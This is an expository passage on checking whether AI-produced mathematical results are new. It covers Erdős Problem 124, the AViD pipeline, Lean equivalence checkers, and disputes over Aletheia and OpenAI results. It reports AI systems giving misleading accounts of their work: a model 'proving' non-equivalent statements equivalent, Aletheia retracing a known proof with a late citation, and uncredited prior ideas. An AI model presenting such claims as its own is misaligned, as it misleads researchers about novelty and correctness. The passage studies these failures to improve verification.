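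Passing to an infinite subsequence of the vectors, a common trick in this field, doesn't help here, because any two vectors in the first row have toroidal distance 1 and the margins in the third row shrink to zero along every subsequence. So anyone who claims that the uniform toroidal version follows from an older theorem has to explain how to construct different vectors.

These examples don't rule out another short derivation, since the fourth row lies in the same space as the others. The published proof is better evidence that the step isn't routine. It takes about 13 pages and does not start from the Elton–Odell theorem. It first deals with spaces that contain a copy of c₀ or of one other standard space. For the remaining spaces, it assumes that no uniformly separated sequence exists and constructs vectors of length close to 1 whose running sums stay bounded. In these spaces, that would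 make a series converge, which is impossible because its terms don't tend to zero.

Earlier papers had also proved the uniform toroidal version for spaces with certain extra geometric properties. These papers may be the most likely source of a false match, because their results have the same conclusion as the new theorem and differ only in a hypothesis. The new theorem's name adds to the risk because it contains the name of the old one.

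### Erdős Problem 124

Two versions of a question can share a number on a website and still need opposite verdicts. Problem 124 starts with whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, called bases, which are all different and all at least 3. They also satisfy

**1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1**

The question is whether every large enough integer is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power of each base used at most once. In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Harmonic's Aristotle, which proved within hours that the answer is yes.

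The version that Aristotle solved allows the exponent 0, so each base also contributes a 1. With those 1s, the answer follows from a known result called Brown's criterion, which applies to a list of positive integers that starts with 1 and never decreases. If every later number is at most one more than the sum of the numbers before it, then every positive integer is a sum of numbers from the list, each used at most once.

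Geneson (2026) recalls the short proof of the criterion in *Deletion thresholds and exponential examples for complete sequences*. Suppose the numbers listed so far give every total from 0 to S, and the next number is c. Adding c to those totals gives every total from c to c + S. The criterion requires c to be at most S + 1, so there is no gap between the two ranges.

To apply this to Problem 124, put all the powers of all the bases into one list. Let c be the next number on the list, and suppose that it is greater than 1. For a base d, the powers already listed are 1, d, d² and so on, up to just before some power dᵉ. They add up to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1). Since dᵉ is not yet on the list, it is at least c, so this sum is at least (c − 1)/(d − 1). Adding the sums for all the bases gives at least

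**(c − 1) × (1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1)) ≥ c − 1**

So c is at most one more than the sum of the numbers before it, as the criterion requires. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. The numbers before 27 add up to 42, and the criterion requires only 26.

The version in a 1996 paper by Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Li is harder:

| | Version that Aristotle solved | Version from 1996 |
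|---|---|---|
| Condition on 1/(d − 1) | The sum is at least 1. | The same |
| Common factors | No condition | No number above 1 divides all the bases. |
| Exponents allowed | 0, 1, 2, … | k, k + 1, k + 2, …, for a chosen k of at least 1 |
| Integers to represent | All large enough ones | The same |

The proof fails when the exponents start at 1, because this removes r ones from the list. The argument then shows only that c is at most r + 1 more than the sum of the remaining numbers before it. Brown's criterion allows an excess of at most 1 and requires the list to start with 1.

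A small example also shows the difference between the two lists of powers. The bases 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 satisfy the first condition, since the sum is about 1.02. Their powers add up to every positive integer if the 1s are included. If the 1s are left out, every power is even, so no odd number is a sum. The condition on common factors excludes this example but doesn't repair the proof.

Erdős asked the easier version on his own in two problem collections in 1997. In the discussion Nguyễn (2025) opened, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Thomas Bloom speculated that Erdős may have meant the harder version and misstated it, and doubted that many people had seriously thought about the easier one. Alexeev agreed that Aristotle had solved one version of the problem and that the 1996 version was still open at the time.

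The easier version counts as known because it is a short step from Brown's criterion, although apparently nobody had published that step. A proof of the harder version would have been new, but a checker that only looks up "Problem 124" and finds the word "solved" would reject it. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* makes this mistake less likely by giving the two versions as separate theorems in Lean, one with exponents starting at 0 and one with exponents starting at any other k.

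Melfi's *On certain positive integer sequences* gives a counterexample to a conjecture by the same four 1996 authors and amends the conjecture. A model that recalls the original version could compare the candidate with a false statement.

### The same word with two definitions

Comparing the wording of two theorems isn't enough if their authors define a word differently. Geneson calls a sequence complete if sums of its terms, each used at most once, give every large enough integer. A stricter definition requires the sums to give every positive integer. The sequence 2, 3, 4, 5, … meets only the first definition, because no sum equals 1.

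The distinction matters for Problem 348, which is to find the numbers m < n for which some sequence stays complete whichever m terms you delete but becomes incomplete whichever n terms you delete. The powers of 2 work for m = 0, and the Fibonacci numbers, starting 1, 1, 2, 3, work for m = 1. Wouter van Doorn had ruled out every larger m under the stricter requirement, and Geneson then did so under the looser one.

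A judge could easily mistake the second result for a repeat of the first, because both can be summarized as "m can be at most 1", but neither obviously implies the other. The looser requirement makes it easier for a sequence to stay complete after m deletions and harder for it to become incomplete after n. Brown's criterion gives the stricter kind of completeness, so Geneson had to prove a new theorem about which totals the first N terms can reach.

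Changing a constant can have just as large an effect. Problem 349 concerns sequences made by rounding down tγ, tγ², tγ³ and so on. A sequence is complete if every sufficiently large integer is a sum of distinct terms. Graham suggested that these sequences are complete for every positive t whenever γ is between 1 and the golden ratio, about 1.618. Van Doorn proved this for γ above 1.2 and up to 1.3, but only for t up to 5. Geneson then showed that for one γ in that range, some larger t makes every term even, so no sum is odd. A judge that applies van Doorn's theorem without its limit on t is using a false statement and could reject a correct counterexample.

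### False matches in AViD's tests

AViD's documented errors came more from which papers it compared than from the mathematics. Its judge rated a 2018 paper equivalent to a 2012 article, and AViD matched three of the seven closely examined articles to themselves.

Porto's date filter removes the first kind of error in clear cases. It discarded three candidates dated after the 2012 article. The filter has only the year and month for arXiv papers, which it reads from their identifiers, and only the year of publication for journal papers in Matlas. AViD keeps any search result that has no date, and turns the filter off if the article being checked has none.

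Filtering by month can't show who came first when several people are working on the same problem. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The counterexample was in three dimensions and extended immediately to all higher ones, and within days other people were circulating families of higher-dimensional counterexamples. Porto suggests using the exact submission date instead of the month.

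Filtering by publication date can also hide prior work. Suppose a theorem appears as a preprint in 2019 and in a journal in 2022. If the index contains only the journal version, the filter will discard it when checking an article from 2020. The filter can also treat a newer theorem as prior work when an author adds it to a later version of a preprint, because the preprint's identifier still carries the original date.

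The date filter hardly matters for a statement that a program has just generated, because almost everything in the index is older. It matters mainly when people test a checker on old papers, where an uncorrected error can make the checker look better or worse than it is.

AViD excludes the paper being checked by its identifier to prevent self-matches. It also keeps a list of the theorems it has already processed from that paper, so it doesn't mistake them for someone else's work. Porto had corrected the self-match error in one part of the program, but it remained in another. Excluding a paper by its identifier may also miss a second copy of the same work, such as a journal version or a thesis chapter.

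For the withdrawn paper that repeated a result of Hardy and Littlewood, AViD's match was correct but irrelevant, because the author had never claimed the matched theorem as new. A checker can avoid this by first separating the results a paper claims as its own from those it quotes.

After these corrections, one match remained, on a control article that had not been withdrawn. This match can't be used to estimate how often AViD makes false matches, because the Lean translation contained only one direction of the theorem. The translations of the other two controls were also wrong, so Porto's test gives no false-match rate. The errors above are examples of what can go wrong and can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

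Porto also compared texts directly, without Lean or a judge, by giving each paper a similarity score. He tested whether papers withdrawn as duplicates scored differently from the controls and found no significant difference across 37 papers (p = 0.854). If the two groups were alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 85% of the time.

This is weak evidence that similarity is useless. Even with equal groups and normally distributed scores, a test on 37 papers would have missed a difference of nearly one standard deviation about one time in five. The groups were unequal, and Porto had to exclude papers from which he couldn't extract a statement, which removed controls about twice as often as withdrawn papers. A simpler explanation may be that the indexes lacked most of the earlier works that the withdrawn papers duplicated, as Porto's search for twelve of them suggests, so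 most withdrawn papers had no true match to score highly against.

An earlier version of the test seemed to work, but most of its strong matches were between a paper and itself. When a similarity score separates old results from new ones, the first thing to check is whether papers are matching themselves.

### Checking a proposed match

Most of these errors can be caught by comparing the candidate with the actual source, starting with the cheapest checks.

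The first step is to open the cited page and copy the theorem exactly, together with the definitions it uses and any assumptions made earlier in the paper. Acuaviva and Acuaviva, for example, state at the start of their proof that all spaces are complex. Over the real numbers, only 1 and −1 have absolute value 1, so the same formula would be a weaker condition. Copying the theorem from the source catches invented references and misremembered theorems, but not a published theorem that is false. It takes minutes if the paper is free online, but far longer if someone has to find a thesis in a library or translate a German article.

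The next step is to check the dates and make sure the source isn't another copy of the paper the candidate came from. A program can do this with very little compute, but undated sources, preprints revised after they first appeared, and papers published within days of each other will need further checking.

Then set the two statements side by side, one hypothesis at a time. The source covers the candidate only if:

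- every hypothesis of the source holds whenever the candidate's hypotheses do
- the conclusion of the source gives the candidate's conclusion.

It is easy to confuse which statement's extra hypotheses matter. If the source needs a hypothesis that the candidate lacks, the source may not apply. An extra hypothesis in the candidate only narrows its claim, so the source can still cover it. The older toroidal results fail this test because they need geometric properties that the new theorem doesn't assume. A model can draft the comparison in one response, and a specialist can probably check it in a few minutes. The method works badly when the two statements use different vocabulary, because someone must first translate one into the terms of the other.

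If the match still looks plausible, the next check is a written derivation of the candidate from the source. It should start with the theorem as printed, end with the candidate as stated, and show where each hypothesis is used. This is the best protection against a judge that mistakes the candidate for the famous version, because the derivation has to justify any hypothesis of the theorem that the candidate doesn't supply. For the harder version of Problem 124, the gap appears as soon as you try to write down the inequality for Brown's criterion.

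A derivation takes more work than the earlier steps because someone has to read it closely. Acuaviva and Acuaviva noticed that their model sometimes called a step "immediate" when it still needed checking. A proof assistant can do some of that checking. If a model fails to find a derivation, one may still exist. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution to the version with 1s, though that solution takes only a few lines.

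A separating example can show more quickly that the two statements differ. This is an object that satisfies the candidate's hypotheses but not the source's, or the source's conclusion but not the candidate's. In number theory, a program can often test thousands of cases in seconds, but for Banach spaces someone usually has to construct the example by hand.

Such an example shows that the source doesn't directly contain the candidate, but a less direct derivation may still exist. True theorems hold in every example, so for the toroidal theorem we could use examples to distinguish only the conditions on individual sequences. Finding no example proves even less. For instance, the correct sequence for Problem 321 and the wrong one in the OEIS agreed for 20 terms.

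When a search returns 20 results per candidate, a program can run the first three steps on all 20. People can then work through derivations and examples for only the two or three results that remain.

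## Using a proof assistant to test whether two results are the same

A proof assistant can check a derivation of the candidate result from an earlier theorem. If both statements are in Lean and a short automatic proof leads from the known theorem to the candidate, the candidate isn't new. This check doesn't rely on a model judge, whose verdicts can be erratic. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examines ten pairs of Lean statements in which GPT-5.2 had accepted one as a faithful translation and rejected the other. Lean proved the two statements equivalent in nine of the ten pairs. In one pair, the statements were identical word for word, but GPT-5.2 had graded them 10 and 2.

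### Looking for a one-step proof in Mathlib

Lean's simplest tool for this is the command `exact?`. You enter the candidate as a goal, and `exact?` searches Mathlib for a single theorem that proves it. If the goal is "the interior of an open set is the set itself", it returns the library theorem that says so. It can also find a theorem that has the goal as a special case. If the theorem holds for all n and the goal is the case n = 100, Lean only has to fill in the variable.

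But because exact? is limited to a single step, it may miss a known theorem that is stated slightly differently. For example, Mathlib's theorem about trees is "edges plus one equals vertices", and deriving "edges equal vertices minus one" from it also requires a fact about subtraction.

In *LeanConjecturer*, Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025) used `exact?` as a novelty filter. They gave OpenAI's o3 model 40 Mathlib files, one at a time, and asked for variations on the theorems in each. Conjectures that passed the filter went into the next round, for up to 15 rounds per file.

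| Stage | Conjectures left |
|---|---|
| o3 writes a conjecture. | 12,289 |
| Lean can read it. | 10,950 |
| exact? finds no one-step proof. | 4,130 |
| The tactic aesop can't prove it. | 3,776 |

The exact? filter removed 6,820 conjectures, or 62% of the valid ones, some because they were already in Mathlib and others because they repeated earlier conjectures.

Onda and colleagues point out that some of the remaining 3,776 statements may be false, since neither filter tests for truth. They also gave 192 conjectures about interiors and closures to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs. It proved 47, and 50 after further training. The rest were false or too hard for it.

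The conjectures that were proved show why absence from Mathlib is a poor sign of novelty. One of them is that the union of two semi-open sets is semi-open. A set is semi-open if it is contained in the closure of its interior, like the set of numbers from 0 up to but not including 1. Norman Levine proved this conjecture in 1963, in the paper that introduced semi-open sets. The generated file defines "semi-open" itself, so no Mathlib theorem could refer to that definition. A related system, described in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025), rediscovered a research-level theorem.

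People can also overlook a result that is already in Mathlib. *MathlibLemma* (2026) submitted six machine-generated lemmas to the library, all with proofs that Lean had checked. Mathlib merged three and rejected one because the library already covered it, and the researchers didn't pursue the other two.

### Statements that a tactic can prove alone

A tactic is a command that builds part of a Lean proof. The tactic simp simplifies expressions using library equations, such as turning n + 0 into n. Another, aesop, searches for a proof by combining logical rules and simplifications. If either tactic proves the candidate on its own, the candidate is too easy to count as new, even if nobody has published it.

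Porto tested this idea on 24 theorems, trying up to six tactics on each until one succeeded. The tactics proved six theorems, including 2 + 2 = 4 and n ≤ n + 1, and left 18 unproved. He counts 22 of the 24 results as correct. The other two had no agreed answer. One was a statement about even numbers that a language model produced when he asked it for an original theorem, and the tactic aesop proved it. The other was "if n is even, then n + 0 is even", which he had written to test a different part of the system.

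The score of 22 out of 24 is better than it looks, since there were no clear mistakes. But Porto put the test set together himself, and only four of the 22 theorems were meant to be trivial.

The test measures what Lean's tactics can prove, which differs from what a mathematician finds obvious. The 18 unproved statements include "a number is even exactly when 2 divides it". But the tactic norm_num has a built-in shortcut for proving that √2 is irrational. To stop this classical theorem from counting as trivial, AViD skips norm_num whenever a statement contains the word "Irrational". Anyone using a newer version of Lean would need to check for similar shortcuts.

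### AViD's decision tree

AViD runs its tests roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Step | Test | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Try the six automatic tactics. | Trivial | Go to step 2. |
| 2 | Search Mathlib by meaning. | Go to step 5. | Go to step 3. |
| 3 | Run exact? for up to 15 seconds. | Go to step 5. | Go to step 4. |
| 4 | Search TheoremSearch and Matlas, and have a model judge the results. | Known if equivalent; human review if broader or narrower | New statement |
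| 5 | Compare the candidate's proof with Mathlib's. | New proof if they differ enough; otherwise redundant | Inconclusive if no lemmas are left to compare; pending if there is no proof |

The order of steps 2 and 3 is a weakness. AViD runs `exact?` only if the Mathlib search returns nothing, but the search has no similarity filter and returned something for every textbook theorem that Porto tested. `exact?` therefore never ran on those theorems, although it is the more trustworthy check because it supplies a proof.

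A safer design would have Lean try to prove the candidate from each theorem the search returns. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) suggests a similar method for finding library theorems that imply a claim, with a short time limit for each attempt. The attempt would usually fail for a theorem that is merely on the same topic.

### Comparing proofs by the lemmas they use

When Mathlib already contains the candidate statement, AViD can still ask whether the proof is new. It lists the lemmas, theorems and definitions that each proof uses and calculates the Jaccard distance between the two lists:

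**distance = 1 − (number of items in both lists) / (number of items in either list)**

The distance is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. AViD counts the proofs as different if the distance is above 0.5.

Before comparing the lists, AViD removes everything that appears in the theorem's own statement, along with Lean's basic machinery. Otherwise most proofs would look alike. Porto cites a study of Mathlib in which one basic fact, that everything equals itself, was used 69,580 times.

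The method works as intended on two proofs that √2 is irrational. Both can start by supposing that √2 = a/b, so that a² = 2b². The first uses divisibility by primes. If a/b is in lowest terms, a must be even, which forces b to be even too, a contradiction. The second counts factors of 2. A square has an even number of them, so a² has an even number while 2b² has an odd number, and the two can't be equal.

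After filtering, the Lean version of one proof uses 9 items and the other uses 14. They share 5 basic facts of arithmetic, so there are 9 + 14 − 5 = 18 distinct items, and the distance is 1 − 5/18 ≈ 0.72. AViD therefore counts the proofs as different, which agrees with Porto's judgement.

The method failed on Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes. In Lean, both turned into a call to the Mathlib theorem for this result, so Euler's idea was no longer in the proof that AViD examined. Only two items were left after filtering, and the proofs shared one of them, for a distance of 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. This is right on the threshold, so AViD would classify the proofs as the same. One more unshared item would have raised the distance to 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67, and AViD would have classified them as different.

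A better threshold wouldn't solve the main open technical problem, which *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* identifies as comparing a proof that cites a lemma with one that writes out the lemma's proof.

A large distance can also be misleading. Two proofs of the formula for 1 + 2 + … + n had nothing in common after filtering, so their distance was 1, the same as for two unrelated theorems. A proof could be that far from another just because it uses different library lemmas, without containing any new idea.

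Porto tried the measure on only five pairs. In his experiments on real papers, AViD translated the statements but not the proofs, so the proof comparison never affected a verdict. Early attempts to have AViD formalize proofs from other people's papers all failed, so for now it can compare a new proof only with proofs in Mathlib.

### Files that compile without stating the theorem

All these tests depend on an accurate translation into Lean. A file compiles if Lean accepts everything in it, but Lean can't tell whether the file says what the paper says. Porto found five ways for a file to compile without stating the intended theorem:

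| What the file contained | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| No statements at all | The theorem was missing. |
| A definition that made every number a "congruent number" | The definition was a placeholder. |
| A correct definition | The theorem that used it was missing. |
| A definition containing "sorry", Lean's marker for an unfinished part | Part of the definition was blank. |
| One direction of an "if and only if" theorem | Half the theorem was missing. |

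In Porto's first run, all five files were empty, so he required each file to contain at least one real declaration. The next file met that requirement with a placeholder, and a different failure got past each later fix.

He then checked seven translations by hand and judged four to be faithful. All four came from withdrawn papers, while the three from control papers were wrong. One of these defined a random event as the set of all possible outcomes. The withdrawn papers had an advantage because Porto had chosen the translation model for its performance on that group. The control papers may also have had more complicated theorems. Seven translations are too few to give a general error rate, but they show that a translation can compile and still be wrong, so someone has to read the statement.

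A wrong translation can cause both kinds of error. A congruent number is a whole number that is the area of a right triangle with rational sides. For example, 6 is congruent because of the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. Suppose that the Lean file uses the placeholder definition, which makes every number congruent:

- A new theorem that certain large numbers are congruent becomes trivial. Lean can prove it by unfolding the definition, so the check makes a false match.
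- Fermat's theorem that 1 is not congruent becomes false. Lean can't derive it from any correct theorem, so the check may miss the prior result and call Fermat's theorem new.

Leaving out half of an "if and only if" theorem can also cause a false match. If the remaining half is old and the missing half is new, the check will find the old half and reject the whole theorem as known.

### Checking whether two Lean statements are equivalent

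The strictest test in common use is definitional equality. Two statements pass if Lean can make them identical by unfolding definitions and computing. The checker in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) uses this test, so renaming a variable makes no difference. But the test misses very simple rewordings. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) points out that it treats 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 = 2 as the same, but not x + y = z and y + x = z. AViD doesn't use definitional equality yet, though Porto plans to add it.

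A looser test is to prove each statement from the other, which is how *ProofBridge* (2025) checks translations. But all theorems are logically equivalent, so with a strong enough prover, any two of them can pass. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* that this is now a practical problem even for Fermat's Last Theorem, since Lean has a proof of it.

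A checker called BEq+ deals with this by limiting the prover. It assumes the first statement and tries to prove the second with a fixed series of tactics, starting with `exact?`, then does the same in reverse. This works well for hard theorems but less well for easy ones. *AIProver* (2026) explains that if the tactics can prove a theorem without using the assumed statement, they can prove it whatever that statement is, so BEq+ accepts a special case of the theorem as equivalent to it.

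Li and colleagues give an example in which BEq+ accepted two very different statements as equivalent. One is that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space have disjoint open sets around them. The other is that two closed sets with no points in common are disjoint, which is true by definition. BEq+ accepted them because Lean could prove the first directly from a Mathlib theorem.

Their own checker examines the finished proof instead. It allows only certain kinds of steps, such as rearranging the logic, rewriting with a library equation, changing variables, and dropping part of a claim. It also checks that the proof needs the assumed statement.

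They compared it with BEq+ on 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif, a collection introduced in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024). Each pair consists of a trusted Lean version of a mathematical statement and another attempt at translating the statement, which a human has labeled as faithful or not.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | Recall with the original labels |
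|---|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | 95.8% | 61.8% | 48.8% |
| Li and colleagues' search | 100% | 65.6% | 51.4% |

Recall is the share of equivalent pairs that the checker accepts. The first two columns use corrected labels. Li and colleagues changed 102 labels from "equivalent" to "not equivalent", and reviewed 88 of those pairs because their own programs had not accepted them. People made the final decisions, but choosing pairs this way could favour the new checker, so the last column is a useful lower estimate.

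Giving the search about nine times as much computing time added at most three pairs. Li and colleagues gained more by having a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write the proofs, which they then checked with a program that applies similar rules. With the best prompt, the program accepted proofs for 330 of 407 equivalent pairs (81.1%).

Those checks were necessary because, when the prompt allowed any valid proof, GPT-5.6 Sol "proved" that about two in five of 104 non-equivalent pairs were equivalent. The program rejected every one, but this perfect score is partly due to how the pairs were selected, since most of the 104 came up for review after the program had failed to accept them.

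Yu and colleagues instead use a checker called ACE. For theorems of the form "if A, then B", it compares the assumptions with each other and the conclusions with each other. They tested it against BEq+ and LeanScorer, which uses a language model to compare a Lean statement with the original text.

| Share of pairs accepted as equivalent | BEq+ | LeanScorer | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 787 pairs that make the same claim | 59–69% | 81% | 57–59% |
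| 2,236 pairs that people labelled different | 0.1–0.7% | 5.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 50 unrelated pairs that Lean can prove | 94–96% | 4% | 0% |

The ranges cover different provers. The strongest prover gave BEq+ its best result on the 787 matching pairs, but also raised its false acceptances in the second row from 2 pairs to 16. The third row is an artificial stress test, so its results don't show that BEq+ is usually wrong.

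Another set of 50 pairs had small changes of meaning, such as an extra assumption that a group's operation is commutative. LeanScorer accepted 42% of these. ACE accepted none, rejected 74% and reported the rest as inconclusive.

### From checking translations to checking novelty

These checkers were designed for translations, where each statement must imply the other. A novelty check only needs to test whether the earlier result implies the candidate.

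This makes ACE a poor fit. It rejects a contrapositive unless something else connects the two versions. It also requires every variable to have a counterpart, so it would reject the case n = 100 of a theorem about all n. Rejecting these candidates would be correct in a translation test, but both are known results. The steps that Li and colleagues allow include taking a contrapositive and specialising a variable. Their program also approved a proof in one direction for 49 to 70 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs, depending on the prompt. If such a proof derives the candidate from the earlier result, the candidate is known.

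The recall figures probably don't apply to comparisons between papers either. ProofNetVerif compares two translations of the same statement, so their wording is usually similar from the start. Two papers from different fields can use different objects, and someone may need to work out how those objects correspond before Lean can help compare the results.

A proof that doesn't use the source is less of a problem for a novelty check if it is very short, because the candidate then follows easily from Mathlib. It is a much bigger problem if a strong model can write a long proof. Such a model might prove the uniform toroidal version of the Elton–Odell theorem from scratch. That proof would pass as a derivation from Kottman's theorem, or even from an unrelated fact such as 1 + 1 = 2, and the check would reject a new theorem as already known.

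A simple precaution is to run the prover twice under the same short limit, once with the source as an assumption and once without it:

| Short proof with the source? | Short proof without it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The candidate is known because it follows from the source. |
| Yes | Yes | The candidate follows easily from the library, so it isn't new, but the source isn't the reason. |
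| No | No | Undecided |

The prover may have missed a proof, so the third row doesn't show that the source doesn't imply the candidate, let alone that the candidate is new.

For this test, you can state the earlier theorem in Lean and mark its proof "sorry", as BEq+ does, instead of proving it. For the easier version of Erdős Problem 124, you would assume Brown's criterion and ask a model to derive the answer. The tactics might not find the necessary inequality on their own, but Lean can check each step once a model or a person has written it.

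The assumed theorem needs careful checking, because anything follows from a false assumption. Suppose someone states Brown's criterion without the condition that the list starts with 1. The list 2, 3, 4, … would then satisfy the criterion, which would wrongly imply that 1 is a sum of numbers from the list. Lean could use that contradiction to prove the harder version of Problem 124, and the check would reject a new solution.

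Using a proof assistant is worthwhile when a search has narrowed the results to one or two plausible sources and the necessary definitions are in Mathlib. If the definitions are missing, someone has to formalize them first, which can take much longer than reading the two theorems side by side.

Lean can't find a source unless someone has formalized it. Its `exact?` tactic would not have found Rogers's theorem in a 1966 book, or Marshall Hall's example from 1947, without a Lean version to search. The twelve earlier works that Porto looked for were missing even from TheoremSearch and Matlas, which are far larger than any formal library.

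## Giving a verdict when the search finds nothing

When the search engines, the reworded queries and Lean all find nothing, people usually report the result as new. The best record of how reliable that verdict is comes from Feng and colleagues, who published Aletheia's failures on the Erdős problems along with its successes and later corrected their paper.

### From 700 problems to four new answers

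The team ran Aletheia from 2 to 9 December 2025 on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia includes a verifier that looks for mistakes in its answers. Mathematicians graded the 212 answers that passed.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own verifier | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
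| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Answers that still looked new on 5 February 2026 | 4 |

Of the 200 graded answers, 137 (68.5%) had fundamental flaws. Another 50 were valid proofs, but they answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask. In some of these cases, the site or Erdős himself had worded the question badly. More often, nobody had told Aletheia which of two standard definitions the site uses.

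Those 50 answers can mislead a novelty check. A misread question is often much easier than the real one, so mathematicians have little reason to publish an answer to it, and a search for earlier answers will probably find nothing.

The team once believed nine of its solutions were new. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, claimed five, and the 5 February version claims four.

| | First version | Version of 5 February |
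|---|---|---|
| Apparently new, in whole or in part | 5 (Problems 652, 654, 935, 1040, 1051) | 4 (652, 654, 1040, 1051) |
| Solved by Aletheia, then found in the literature by people | 3 (397, 659, 1089) | 4 (397, 659, 935, 1089) |
| Found in the literature by Aletheia | 5 (333, 591, 705, 992, 1105) | 5 (the same) |

The only difference is Problem 935, which changed rows after Wouter van Doorn recognised his own construction. Every reduction, from nine to five and then to four, came from checking the literature, not from finding mistakes in the mathematics. Feng and colleagues call their classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty", because further searching can easily move an answer out of the first row but will hardly ever move one in.

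The team doesn't think any of the four results would make a research paper on its own. The strongest concerns Problem 1051, which asks whether the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … must be irrational when the whole numbers a₁ < a₂ < … grow fast enough. Earlier papers deal with closely related sums, but the team found none that fully settles this one. That is better evidence of novelty than a search that returns nothing, because the team evidently reached the right part of the literature and could say where the known results stopped.

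### Problems 333 and 897

In Problem 333, A is a set that makes up a vanishing share of the whole numbers. The question is whether there is always a thin set B such that every member of A is the sum of two members of B. "Thin" means that the number of members of B up to N becomes negligible compared with √N as N grows.

Aletheia's answer in December retraced the argument of the 1977 paper by Erdős and Newman. It cited the paper only in its last line, and without that citation the answer would have looked like a discovery.

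When Kevin Barreto posted GPT-5.2's proof at Christmas, the correction took only hours because the DeepMind team already had the reference. The user KoishiChan posted that reference on the problem's page. If the team hadn't happened to run the same problem earlier that month, the claim might have stood for much longer.

The same thing happened with Problem 897. Someone announced an AI solution, and then an earlier solution turned up in the literature. Feng and colleagues also list AI solutions to Problems 281, 397 and 1026 that people announced as new and later found to be redundant.

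### How OpenAI's releases dealt with earlier work

OpenAI's releases in the second half of 2026 covered harder problems, and the disputes shifted from whether the theorems were already known to whether the ideas were. When the company announced ten results in August, it claimed in its press release that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Mathematicians gave two counterexamples in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

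The first result concerns how tightly balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016, and the OpenAI paper presented it as its own.

The second result answers a long-standing question about groups, which are algebraic systems with one operation. It shows that at least one group is not "sofic", meaning that simpler groups can't approximate it in a particular way. The key step combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, said that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, and he faulted the company's publicity for leaving them out. OpenAI later reworded the press release.

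The paper and the press release therefore gave readers two different verdicts on the same result.

OpenAI made more modest claims about the 722 manuscripts it released in October. It described them as raw research data and conceded that some results without a Lean proof might contain errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI set up a procedure for revisions and citations and promised better citations in future releases. Hector Pasten, a mathematician at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, noticed that the manuscripts he looked at cited other authors better, though this is one reader's impression of a few papers.

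The corrections so far have mostly concerned the mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, the revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements and clarified hypotheses, and only one listed change was to a citation.

None of these corrections concerned a theorem that someone had already proved. But this is weak evidence that all the theorems are new, because a reader has to understand a theorem to recognise it as old. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin.

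The word "open" is also less informative for some of these problems than for others. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suspected the model had posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not reply when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, nobody had tried to answer those questions before, and probably nobody had searched for an answer.

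A literature search can't settle whether a result drew on someone's unpublished work, because that work doesn't appear in any index. OpenAI claims to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, and a search that found nothing would be compatible with either account.

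It is also unclear which proof a checker should examine. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the one in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, each proof needs its own comparison with earlier work, since one could borrow an idea that the other doesn't use.

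### Results a model remembers

A model can reproduce a proof from its training text without naming the source, as Aletheia very likely did for Problem 1089. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts that text well. If a proof appears in the text, especially in several places, the model may be able to write it out in different words without looking anything up.

A clean log can't rule this out, and the other available checks leave gaps too:

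| Check | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The log shows that the model never opened the source. | Copying from that page during the run | Copying from another page, or remembering the source from training |
| The source appeared after the training data ended. | Remembering that source | Remembering an older source for the same argument |
| The proof differs from the published one. | Close copying | Borrowing the main idea |

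Problem 935 passes the first two checks for van Doorn's comment. But its starting point, that solutions of x² − 8y² = 1 give pairs of consecutive numbers, is a standard fact with older published sources.

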